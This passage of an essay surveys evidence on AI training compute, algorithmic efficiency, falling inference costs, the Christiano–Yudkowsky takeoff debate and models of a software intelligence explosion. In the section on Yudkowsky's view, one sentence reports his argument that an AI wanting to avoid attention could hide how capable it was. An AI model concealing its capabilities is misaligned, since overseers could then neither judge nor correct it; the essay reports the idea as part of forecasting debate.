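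Some developers also use compute much more efficiently than others. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They predicted each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from its training compute, release period and developer. Progress shared by the whole field had the same effect as using 7.5 times more compute over the period, or a little over threefold a year. But the best developer used compute about 61 times as efficiently as small developers. Among models from one developer, after allowing for release date, those at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th.

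Microsoft, the developer with the 61-fold advantage, trained its Phi models partly on synthetic text, which Epoch AI gives as an example of how better data can save training compute. Some of the advantage may therefore come from compute used for other models, the same problem as with DistilBERT.

Mertens and colleagues give several figures for the importance of compute, and each measures something different. Compute explains 32% of the variation in scores among all 809 models, but it accounts for 88% of the estimated performance of GPT-4.5, the highest-scoring model in the final period. The second figure is much higher because training compute at the frontier had grown nearly 5,000-fold, far more than any efficiency gain they measured. Their calculation also assumes parallel curves, so any gain that needed both a better method and more compute may be attributed to either one.

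### When developers choose their own compute

How much compute developers use may depend on how good their methods are. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows how this can distort estimates from historical data. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues assume that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given date. If the developers with the best algorithms also train on the most data, this analysis attributes some algorithmic gains to scale and underestimates algorithmic progress. If developers with good algorithms see less need to scale up, the analysis overestimates it.

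Whitfill thinks either is possible, but finds a hint that the published rate is too high. In experiments that held the method fixed, the exponent that links loss to the amount of training data was about 0.37, while Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated about 0.04 from the historical record. They divide by this exponent to calculate the rate of progress, so using 0.37 instead would lower the rate about ninefold. If that reduction applied to the whole estimate, the compute needed to reach a given loss would halve every six years instead of every eight months.

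Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument and doesn't attribute the gap to a single cause, since the two studies differ in many ways. In simulations with a true rate of progress of 45% a year, the estimated rate was 16.5% when good algorithms tended to go with large datasets, and 93% when they tended equally strongly to go with small ones. The exact numbers depend on how much developers differ. A lasting solution would be to vary compute or algorithms deliberately in experiments, as Gundlach and colleagues did on a small scale.

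### How fast does AI software improve?

Software progress is the reduction in the training compute needed for a given performance, due to better algorithms and data. Estimates range from about twofold to 20-fold per year, with much wider margins of error. Researchers make these estimates in three main ways.

The simplest method is to choose a level of performance and track the least compute that any model has needed to reach it. The result can depend heavily on the level chosen. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) reports that the compute needed for 60% accuracy on an image recognition test halved every 7.7 months, which is about a threefold reduction a year. For 88% accuracy, it halved every 0.67 months, which is a reduction of more than 200,000-fold a year. Few models have reached the high levels, and only recently, so a single efficient model can produce an absurd trend. Epoch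 AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 with similar performance and roughly a fifth of the training compute. Treated as a trend, that is a fivefold improvement every month. The sensible interpretation is that the two companies differed in efficiency, which is Whitfill's point.

A low fixed level of performance gives a steadier measure but misses gains that appear only at larger scale. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training needed to match GPT-2's pretraining loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

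Another approach is to fit a statistical model to many systems at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues used the losses of about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023, and added a term to the scaling law that makes algorithms steadily more efficient each year. They found that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 2 to 22 months. They also tried three versions with other kinds of scaling exponent, including exponents that change over time, and these predicted held-out results almost as well as the version they chose. It is therefore hard to tell from the historical record whether better methods shift the curve or make it steeper. No pair of models in their data showed an efficiency gain of even 10,000-fold, so the 22,000-fold figure is an extrapolation.

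The third approach, in Ho, Denain and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measures the effect of compute within families of models that share a recipe. They assume

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

where k is the gain from compute and b is the quality of the methods and data. Three generations of Meta's Llama models gave an average k of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. The result changes greatly with the family. With k from Llama 2, the yearly gain is fourfold, and with the lower k from Llama 3.1 it is 20-fold. Ho, Denain and colleagues say that k might itself change as methods improve, but they had too little data to test this.

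Epoch AI's review also lists a statistical estimate by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, and one by Aaron Scher based on fixed levels of capability. These are the main figures for language models:

| Estimate | Basis | Yearly efficiency gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | small experiments, extrapolated | 2.2-fold | not given as a yearly rate |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | historical losses | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
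| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | statistical model | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | capability scores, Llama slopes | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Scher | compute at fixed capability | 16-fold | 2 to 200 around a best guess of 20 |
| Epoch AI's review | overall judgment | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different things. Gundlach and colleagues deal mostly with model design and include little of the gain from better data. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues consider only pretraining, while the later estimates include some gains from reinforcement learning and other post-training. None of the estimates covers post-training fully, because companies publish little about how much compute it uses.

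Epoch AI's figure of 10-fold a year is a personal guess by the essay's author, who admits it might change from day to day. At that rate, the methods behind DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, would have to be about a million times as efficient as those behind GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. The author notes this implication and adds that the two designs are not very different. Better data and scale-dependent gains could explain part of the gain in efficiency, but the author is not sure they explain all of it.

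This uncertainty is large enough to change whether compute or software appears to have contributed more. Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year, as in Sevilla and colleagues' data, and the curves are parallel. If software improves twofold a year, compute accounts for 67% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. That share falls to 38% if software improves 10-fold a year, and to 26% if it improves 50-fold. All three rates of software improvement are within Epoch AI's 80% range.

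## Does a jump that compute explains still count as sudden progress?

Even when extra compute explains an entire jump, people can disagree about whether to expect more jumps like it. Christiano and Shulman think jumps in spending happen mainly in small fields and will become rarer as AI becomes more valuable. Yudkowsky thinks the results are what matter, and that they can jump even when the underlying technology has barely changed.

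### The argument from low spending

Christiano told Yudkowsky that DeepMind could make so much progress in Go because "there was extremely little investment in playing better go". Shulman, in a discussion with Yudkowsky, agreed that DeepMind had "increased $ spent on Go software enormously".

They argue that a team can multiply a field's spending by 100 or 1,000 only if the field was spending very little before. If a field is worth a lot of money, Christiano says, "generally a bunch of people will be trying" to make progress in it, so its spending is already high. Since nobody has an unlimited budget, leaps in spending should shrink as a field grows. Christiano concludes that big jumps get "much much rarer as technologies become more important". He says this is what usually happens, and he applies it to new ideas as well as to compute, because people in a crowded field quickly find the easy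 improvements.

A few companies can afford to scale up a $10 million experiment 1,000-fold, which costs $10 billion, but nobody can afford the $10 trillion needed to scale up a $10 billion experiment by the same factor.

Go fits the argument well, since one or two people had built most of the earlier programs. The step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 fits too. When Yudkowsky asked how anyone would measure the progress from one to the other, Christiano replied that GPT-3 had also taken about 100 times as much money. Yudkowsky puts the cost of training GPT-3 at $12 million, so developers could afford the increase only because earlier language models had been cheap.

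The atomic bomb fits less well with the argument that sudden leaps happen in fields with little earlier spending. By Christiano's estimate, the United States accounted for about 35% of the world's munitions spending during the Second World War, and the Manhattan Project took only a couple of percent of munitions spending. Heavy spending on weapons in general did not prevent a leap by a new kind of weapon. The argument holds if the relevant field is nuclear weapons, where earlier spending was tiny, but then it offers little reassurance about AI, because somebody could find a new approach within AI that has also had little investment.

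Christiano regards the bomb as close to the limit of what is plausible. He notes that it took years, cost tens of billions of dollars, and came from the country that spent the most on weapons. He thinks a new approach usually starts out worse than the old one and, in important fields, attracts serious money well before it overtakes the old one. His examples include solar power and digital computers. Observers can then follow two gradual curves and estimate when they will cross. He makes one exception, for a large private project kept secret for years, whose steady progress looks like a sudden jump to outsiders.

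That exception matters more for AI now than when Christiano described it in 2021, because OpenAI and Anthropic both have unreleased models.

### Does money arrive as soon as a field is valuable?

Yudkowsky doubts that valuable research attracts money promptly. He told Christiano that he would not be surprised if "human civilization neglects to invest a ton of effort in a research frontier", and that the decisive advance in AI might come from an area that few people had worked on for two years.

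High potential value does not guarantee high current spending, and Shulman himself provides some evidence for this. When Yudkowsky complained that gradual forecasts leave out human folly, Shulman answered that historical trends already include it. One of his examples was the world's failure during the 2010s to scale up neural networks as far as the available money allowed. If he is right, companies could have paid for far larger models for years and chose not to. Unspent money of this kind makes a leap possible, so a field can be most exposed to one in the years after a few people see its value but before most investors do.

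Two forecasts from 2018 allow a check on how quickly the money came and how far it could go.

### OpenAI's compute trend and its limits

In 2018 OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or roughly tenfold a year. From 1959 to 2012, it had doubled about every two years. Better chips contributed to the faster growth, but most of it came from researchers paying to use more chips at once. OpenAI thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop soon. The largest runs used hardware that cost only a few million dollars, while the world spent about a trillion dollars a year on hardware.

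*Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey 2018), published by AI Impacts, calculates how long spending could keep up with a tenfold yearly increase in the compute used by the largest AI experiments. The price of a given amount of computation was falling tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest experiment had to rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey started from about $10 million for AlphaGo Zero, including preliminary experiments, and set a ceiling of $20 billion for a private company, roughly the research budgets of Amazon and Google at the time. The ceiling for the US government was $200 billion, or 1% of national output, the share that the Manhattan Project took. At that pace, companies would reach their limit in about four years and the government in five or six. Much cheaper specialized chips could extend the trend to about ten years at most.

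Carey described these as upper limits, and the trend ended long before it reached them. According to the LessWrong post *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, the compute used in the largest training runs doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021. At OpenAI's rate, it would have doubled about ten times.

GPT-3, which cost about $12 million, shows how far spending fell behind. On Carey's figures, the largest experiment should have cost between $230 million and $480 million by May 2020. That range falls to between $70 million and $145 million if the calculation starts from the roughly $3 million that Carey guessed AlphaGo Zero's final training run alone had cost.

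If training compute had grown tenfold every year since AlphaGo Zero, training runs would use about 3×10^32 FLOP in late 2026. That is three million times the limit that Anthropic says most of its 2026 models stayed under. Carey had also calculated that, if the trend held, a training run would within three and a half years pass the compute needed to simulate 18 years of a human brain's activity, for which the median estimate was about 6×10^26 FLOP. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than a fifth of that amount.

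The stall partly supports Christiano. The field needed years to catch up with AlphaGo Zero's compute, so the leap mostly brought forward later growth. Anyone who treated the leap as the new normal rate of growth would have made very poor forecasts.

Spending eventually rose steeply. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, an annual rate of almost $40 billion. Its spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. With fourfold growth, Anthropic would have been spending around $10 billion a year in late 2025.

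Anthropic's annual compute bill is about twice Carey's ceiling for a private experiment. The bill also covers serving customers and many smaller experiments, so it does not show that any single run cost $20 billion. But it shows that a ceiling based on 2018 research budgets was too low for what companies would spend once AI earned money.

Shulman's 2021 forecast was more accurate. He expected spending on model size to keep rising, though more slowly than when models cost less than $1 million. Carey's figures imply that the cost of the largest experiments grew five- to eightfold a year before 2018. The two companies' total compute spending is now growing three- to fourfold a year. The comparison is rough because one rate is for the largest experiments and the other is for total spending.

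Budget limits are a much stronger argument today than they were in 2018. Carey's ceiling for private spending was 2,000 times the cost of AlphaGo Zero. Even the ceiling for government spending is only five times Anthropic's current annual compute spending, and at fourfold annual growth the company would reach it in just over a year. Another jump in total spending as large as AlphaGo's is close to impossible at the leading AI companies.

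### Compute can jump without new spending

A company's largest training run uses only some of its chips, so the run can grow much faster than the budget. Suppose a company uses 5% of its chips for three months to train its best model, and then uses 80% of them for six months to train the next one. The second run gets 32 times as much compute even if the company buys no new chips. If training compute normally grows fourfold a year, a 32-fold jump equals two and a half years of growth.

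OpenAI noted in 2018 that most neural network computing went to running finished models rather than training new ones, so companies could move chips to training. Those chips could then no longer serve paying customers, and a company that had moved all its chips could not repeat the move. Reallocation can therefore produce a jump at the frontier, but probably one worth only a few years of progress.

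New methods can also make idle hardware useful. According to OpenAI's history of the trend, large projects from 2014 to 2016 used 10 to 100 graphics processors, and adding more brought diminishing returns. Larger batches, automated searches for better network designs, and the self-play method behind AlphaGo Zero then let researchers use many more chips at once, which gave companies that could already afford the hardware a reason to use it. Specialized chips and faster connections between them also helped.

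A compute-adjusted chart can hide an advance that makes it possible to use more compute. If a new method lets a team use 100 times as many chips, and the result falls on the existing scaling curve, the chart will show the whole improvement as the effect of compute, even though the old method might never have been able to use those chips. One proposed explanation of OpenAI's sudden fall in pretraining loss in 2026 is that the company fixed a problem that had kept it from scaling up.

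Useful capacity can also grow faster than FLOP counts. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its total computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. Running agents depends on memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic speed, so a forecaster who watched only FLOPs would have underestimated how many agents companies could run.

How sudden a compute jump looks also depends on how fast compute was already growing. When compute doubled every two years, a 1,000-fold jump equaled 20 years of progress, well above AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a discontinuity. At fourfold growth a year, the same jump equals five years, and passing the threshold would take a millionfold jump. By that measure, the leading companies can hardly produce a discontinuity through compute alone, but only because ordinary growth has become so fast. Growth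 at that rate still leaves people little time to prepare.

### What people experience

Yudkowsky objects that AlphaGo contained little new technology and still broke the trend in results. Lee Sedol had to play against the program that existed in March 2016, however many processors it used. Similarly, a programmer looking for work competes with the AI systems on sale that year, and a security team has to defend against the systems its attackers can use. For them, performance per FLOP matters only if it affects what AI can do, when, and at what price.

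Astral Codex Ten illustrates how steady growth can have sudden effects by imagining an AI whose IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 would lead to a minor paper, while going from 66 to 200 would transform society. Multiplying hardware by the same factor can also have very unequal effects. The steps from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and from chimpanzees to humans each involved roughly four times as many neurons, but only humans went on to build cities and spacecraft.

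Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting for the ability to do science or build machines, so those abilities could appear suddenly as a side effect. AI companies do look for useful abilities. If a small change would make a product ten times better, they have a strong incentive to find it early and sell an unfinished version. That is a good reason to expect fewer sudden changes in AI than in evolution. But it does not mean we can tell from a scaling curve how useful the next fourfold increase will be, because that depends on which tasks the system becomes able to do well enough.

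Christiano's own test of a slow takeoff also uses raw results. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. Output now grows just under 3% a year, doubling about every 25 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%.

These two invented paths show how the test works:

| Year | Gradual path: growth | Sudden path: growth |
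|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% |
| 2 | 6% | 3% |
| 3 | 12% | 3% |
| 4 | 25% | 3% |
| 5 | 50% | 3% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% |

On the gradual path, output rises 2.2-fold from the start of year 2 to the end of year 5, so it doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. On the sudden path, output rises by only 13% in those four years. The gradual path counts as slow even though the economy takes about five years to go from ordinary growth to doubling in a single year.

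A jump that compute explains still counts as sudden under Christiano's test, which measures output without dividing it by compute. His prediction would fail even if a company had used a million times more chips to cause the sudden growth. He claims that jumps in things as important as world output will be rare, partly because people already spend so much money pursuing them.

Yudkowsky thinks the test would give little warning because he expects output to grow normally until AI is powerful enough to bypass the economy. Astral Codex Ten gives two of his reasons. Regulators may keep useful systems off the market for years, and an AI that wanted to avoid attention could hide how capable it was. Shulman answers the point about regulation sector by sector. Governments hardly regulate how companies develop software, and they already allow robots in factories and warehouses. He expects a lot of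 economic value to appear before AI reaches a broadly human level, though he thinks less than a year might pass between that level and an intelligence explosion.

### How long does an expensive result stay out of reach?

An expensive demonstration may have little effect at first because hardly anyone can afford to repeat it. If the cost of a result falls by a factor of g each year, a result that costs k times too much becomes affordable after

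t = ln(k) / ln(g) years

Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given test score falls 13-fold a year. At that rate, a result that costs 1,000 times too much becomes affordable in about 2.7 years. o3's two settings on ARC-AGI differed 172-fold in compute, and a cost gap of that size would close in two years.

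The estimate tracks the lowest cost of reaching each score. In January 2025, a version of o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question, a 725-fold reduction. That is much faster than the average because costs fall fastest soon after a result first appears, at a rate of 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. If the decline slows steadily between those two rates and then stays at the lower one, a 1,000-fold reduction still takes a little under three years.

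Roodman's full report, *The plunging price of thought* (2026), covers five tests of math, science and games since 2023. Other researchers measure something different and find much slower price declines. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built an index of list prices per token, adjusted for the capability of the models on sale, that fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. A similar index in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), which also adjusts for features such as speed, fell 71% a year.

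| What the estimate follows | Yearly fall | Years to fall 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest way to reach a score, all five tests (Roodman and Bye) | 13-fold | 2.7 |
| The same, math problems | 16- to 19-fold | 2.3 to 2.5 |
| The same, game-based puzzles | 7- to 10-fold | 3.0 to 3.5 |
| List price at equal capability (*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*) | 3.4-fold | 5.6 |
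| List price per token at equal capability (Zhu) | 1.7-fold | 13.5 |

Estimates of how fast the cost of solving problems is falling vary widely from test to test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites work in which the cost fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of math questions and 3.2-fold a year on another.

Roodman and Bye's estimate is the most relevant to when others will be able to repeat an expensive result, because it follows the cheapest way to do so. Zhu's index describes prices across the whole market, including models that few people would choose for the task. But a price per test question leaves out the retries and human checking that real work can require. Zhu could not establish that the price of a completed task had fallen at all, though the data covered too few of the cheapest models to rule out a fast decline.

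Efficiency gains explain only part of the fall in these prices, because chips also get cheaper and competition forces companies to lower their margins. Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's essay, objects that investors have been covering AI companies' losses, which may have made prices fall faster than the technology improved. The estimates are also for using a model, and the cost of training one from scratch falls at a different rate. If better methods cut training compute threefold a year, a 1,000-fold reduction in training cost takes more than six years, or less if chips also get cheaper.

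A capability may also become affordable suddenly. Zhu found that companies rarely cut the prices of existing models, so the price of a given capability falls mostly when new models appear. Half of the index's total decline came in February and September 2025, and the index did not fall at all from January to July 2026. A government that expects a dangerous ability to become gradually cheaper over three years might instead see its price barely change for a year and then drop sharply in one week.

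Open models are further evidence that expensive results spread quickly. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less on several measures.

Whether the biggest spender keeps an advantage depends on the performance measure. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares two companies. One increases its spending on compute exponentially, while the other has a fixed budget and benefits only from better chips and methods. If the measure has a maximum, such as 100% of questions right, the gap between the companies eventually shrinks to zero. If the measure has no maximum and keeps rising fast enough with compute, as time horizons do, the gap never closes.

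Two models' scores can converge while one keeps making many more mistakes than the other. Suppose a richer company's model gets 99% of answers right and a cheaper model gets 90%. Later they reach 99.9% and 99%. The gap in scores has shrunk from 9 points to 0.9, but the cheaper model still makes ten times as many mistakes. For a task in which any mistake is disastrous, the extra compute still provides a large advantage. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that even halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute.

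### What a compute-adjusted series can warn of

A scaling curve lets a forecaster estimate how well a known method would do with a given amount of compute. Shulman said in 2021 that scaling laws had held over eight or nine factors of ten, which made him fairly confident about the next couple but not about the next ten. Yudkowsky had less trust in even short extrapolations, because a trend line can continue after it has stopped measuring what people care about. He recalled that in 2000 people were impressed by processor speeds rising every year, but that trend did not last. People later found other measures of computing that kept improving, but home computers did not get faster between 2010 and 2020 as they had in the 1990s.

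The amount of compute a developer uses next can matter more than the slope of the curve, and the curve does not show it. At the rate Jones measured in Hex, a rival's next program would beat its predecessor in about 70% of games with twice the training compute, and in about 99% with 32 times as much.

Useful warning signs would therefore include the share of a company's chips in its largest run, how much hardware it could reassign, and its upcoming chip deliveries. Deliveries can change quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. The cost of running the finished model also matters because it determines how many people can use it. Outsiders can estimate chip deliveries and look up prices, but companies rarely reveal how they divide their chips between projects.

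Compute adjustment is more useful for identifying what kind of jump has already happened. When Yudkowsky asked what early evidence would favor his view over that of Shulman's side, Shulman named "huge kinks in loss graphs" for automated programming or difficult math problems, provided they came from a discovery much more important than the transformer and not from scaling up. Yudkowsky agreed that such kinks were much more likely on his view, though he did not predict any within three years. OpenAI's loss on its own code bent sharply in 2026, but OpenAI has not published the training compute figures needed to tell whether that meets Shulman's condition.

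## Which measure matters if AI automates AI research?

AI companies could eventually hand the work of improving AI software to AI. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that this could set off a feedback loop. Automated researchers would find better training methods, which would produce more capable or cheaper automated researchers, and these would find the next improvements sooner. If this loop more than offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements, the result would be a software intelligence explosion.

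Such an explosion would have to come from software, because chip factories and data centers take years to build, while a company can run a better training method on the chips it already has. In Forethought's podcast *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), James Tillman and Tom Davidson discuss why this would make a software explosion faster and harder to govern than one that needed new chips and factories. Because the explosion would come from software, the most important measure is performance at fixed compute. If a company's models improved last year only because it trained them with ten times more compute, that improvement is no evidence that an explosion is possible.

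### How strong does the feedback have to be?

Researchers often summarize the strength of the loop in one number, r:

r = (growth rate of algorithmic efficiency) / (growth rate of research input)

Algorithmic efficiency rises when a given level of performance takes less compute. Research input is the effort that goes into finding improvements, and most estimates approximate it by the number of researchers. r is the ratio of their logarithmic growth rates, so if efficiency triples in a year while research input grows 2.4-fold, r is ln 3 / ln 2.4, or about 1.25. Under steady growth, r is also the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

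In the simplest version of the theory, an explosion requires r to be greater than 1. Suppose AI does all the research on fixed hardware, and the amount of AI labor rises in proportion to efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but twice as much labor is available to do it. If the first doubling takes a year, the next three take:

| r | Second doubling | Third | Fourth |
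|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 16 months | 22 months | 29 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

With r = 2, any number of doublings would take less than three and a half years in total. Software has limits, so r would have to fall at some point as software approached them. With r below 1, replacing a few thousand human researchers with a far larger automated workforce would still speed up research at first, even if the gains then slowed.

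*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects published estimates of r. Erdil and colleagues used the history of computer chess, Davidson and Houlden used computer vision, and Ho and Whitfill estimated r for both vision and language models. In *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, Ho and Whitfill argue that experiments are now the best way to improve the evidence.

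| Estimate | Field | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | mostly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Only one of these ranges lies entirely above 1, and both parts of the ratio are uncertain. Epoch AI notes that earlier estimates assumed software was improving threefold a year, while its best guess is now tenfold. With the same growth in research input, the higher rate would roughly double r.

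Counting more kinds of research input could lower r again. Tadepalli counts staff, whose numbers have grown about 2.4-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues also want to include the compute that companies use for experiments and for AI agents that help with research. They cite OpenAI's report in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If including compute makes total research input grow faster than staff numbers, efficiency must also grow faster for r to stay the same.

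### Davidson's fixed-compute correction

Estimates of r use efficiency gains from years when training compute was growing quickly. If some of those gains depended on increasing compute, the estimates are too high for a software explosion, when compute would stay almost constant and such gains would not occur.

Davidson shows how to correct for this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3×10^25 FLOP in 2026, using better methods. The 2025 methods would need 10^26 FLOP to match the 2026 model, so the efficiency gain appears to be 3.3-fold. The company then uses its 2026 methods to train a smaller model with 10^25 FLOP. The 2025 methods would need 2.5×10^25 FLOP to match that model, which is a 2.5-fold gain.

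| Scale of the comparison | Compute used by 2026 methods | Compute 2025 methods would need | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 3×10^25 | 10^26 | 3.3-fold |
| 2025 | 10^25 | 2.5×10^25 | 2.5-fold |

Only the 2.5-fold gain would have been available without more training compute. Davidson considers corrections of this kind small and concludes that scale-dependent methods probably would not slow a software explosion significantly.

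In his example, the correction lowers r by 24%, because ln 2.5 is 24% smaller than ln 3.3. How much that reduction matters depends on where r starts. If research input grows 2.4-fold a year, r falls from 1.38 to 1.05 and remains above the threshold of 1. If it grows threefold, r falls from 1.10 to 0.83, and the model predicts that the loop will fizzle out instead of exploding. Most of the central estimates in the table are close enough to 1 for the correction to matter.

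The correction could also be larger than in Davidson's example. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew about 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in compute. If the gains from a year's new methods depended that strongly on scale, the fixed-compute gain in Davidson's example would be 2.2-fold, and r would fall by about 35%. This is a rather pessimistic case, because most years do not bring a change as important as the transformer.

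How often a company compares its methods matters even more. Forethought's calculation from the same experiments covers eight years and a huge increase in compute, and holding compute fixed roughly halves the growth rate of efficiency. Compute grows much less in one year, so the correction is smaller. If the company in Davidson's example made three comparisons a year, with its methods improving and its compute growing steadily, the total correction for the year would shrink from a factor of 1.33 to about 1.1.

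Davidson's conclusion therefore depends on a guess about how companies measure their gains. He suspects that the rumored tenfold yearly gains come from comparing each new model with the scaling curve of the company's recent methods. If companies instead compared it with a much older method, the correction would be far larger.

A company could test this by publishing the performance of its new methods at the previous year's compute, the scaling curve of its old methods, and the growth in its research input between the two. Training at the previous year's compute would cost less than the frontier model the company had already trained. Repeating the test for several years would show whether the gains at fixed compute were shrinking. Outsiders can't run the test because the data is inside the AI companies.

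### Would software progress stall without more compute?

Davidson's correction removes the extra benefit that existing methods get from larger runs. But researchers might also have needed compute to find those methods, or might need it to find the next ones. Epoch AI notes that the usual models of a software explosion attribute progress to research effort, sometimes combined with compute for experiments. It knows of none that explicitly treats growing training runs as a source of software progress. If a few scale-dependent methods produced most of the measured gains, those models attribute to research effort improvements that came from larger runs.

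Cunningham and colleagues describe two ways in which algorithms and training compute might combine. In the conventional model, capability C is the product of algorithmic quality A and training compute T:

C = A × T

In their extreme case of scale dependence, better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to use them:

C = min(A, T) × T

The numbers below are invented:

| Algorithms (A) | Compute (T) | C = A × T | C = min(A, T) × T |
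|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

In the third row, automated researchers have made the algorithms ten times better, but under the second formula nothing improves until the company gets more compute. The formulas give the same answer whenever compute is ahead of algorithms, so we couldn't tell which one is right using data from such a period.

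If algorithms are ahead, the second formula becomes C = T². Analysts usually calculate algorithmic quality by dividing capability by compute, which here gives T. They would therefore measure algorithmic progress as keeping pace with compute, even if nobody had improved an algorithm for years. An explosion that relied on this progress continuing would stop as soon as compute stopped growing.

Cunningham and colleagues say that Gundlach and colleagues' results conclusively rule out the simple product. That conclusion is reasonable for the change from LSTMs to transformers at the scales tested, but the evidence comes mainly from pretraining loss. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning is probably also scale-dependent, since a model has to succeed sometimes before training can reinforce its successes. However, Forethought knows of no experiment that measures the size of the effect.

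The main reply is that researchers looked for large-scale methods because they expected more compute. Cunningham and colleagues ask why nobody already knows exactly how to build superintelligence and is only waiting for enough computers. They answer that researchers have no reason to look for methods they lack the compute to use, and no way to check that such methods work. Human or automated researchers with a fixed supply of chips might instead concentrate on getting more from small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

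Results from Magic, a small AI company, give this reply some support. According to Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), the company lacked the chips of the largest laboratories and worked on efficiency instead. One of its models matched the text prediction of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro Base with about one-fiftieth of the compute, for roughly $500,000. The advantage over DeepSeek ranged from 45-fold on research papers to 127-fold on math solutions. Magic calculated training compute from model size and the number of training tokens, so the figures exclude experiments and any compute used to prepare data. They also don't measure the research effort each gain required, which is needed to estimate r.

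Progress at Anthropic points in the same direction. *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026), an article in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, reports co-founder Sam McCandlish's statement that much of AI's recent improvement came from better algorithms, which let models reach higher ability with the same training compute or less. If so, the second formula cannot describe a frontier where algorithms are already ahead of compute. But Anthropic's total compute was growing quickly, and its researchers could use it for experiments.

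Experiments may limit automated AI research more than training runs do. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its 2024 research and development compute for experiments and 10% for final training runs. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good in small tests and fail in large ones. Small tests can also miss an idea that works only at scale. Automated researchers with a fixed supply of chips would have to divide it between many small tests that might mislead them and a few large ones.

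Better data could get around the bottleneck. Epoch AI suggests that automated researchers might drive an explosion just by building better environments for reinforcement learning, though data improvements could be scale-dependent too. The essay's author doubts that large gains at fixed compute are easy to find, since researchers would presumably have found them already. After reviewing the evidence, the author considers an explosion less likely than before, but does not think the bottlenecks rule one out, and puts the chance of software improving 100,000-fold in a year at about 15%.

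Forethought adds that scale dependence could make an explosion more likely if it started later. Larger training runs might make new kinds of methods worth finding, so researchers with runs of 10^32 FLOP might have far more left to discover than researchers with runs of 10^27. Past rates of progress at fixed compute would then be a poor guide to what is possible at the larger scale.

The dispute also affects proposals to slow AI down. If most software gains depend on larger training runs, a legal limit on their size would stay effective for longer, and governments would have less need to restrict research. If companies are allowed to keep scaling up, trying to slow algorithmic progress is less promising, because more compute makes scale-dependent methods easier to find.

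### Two estimates from 2026

An r above 1 leads to an explosion only if better software produces enough additional research. While people still do much of the work, doubling the efficiency of AI does not double research effort. Cunningham and colleagues therefore multiply r by how much capability rises with efficiency and by how much research effort rises with capability. The product has to be greater than 1 for an explosion to occur.

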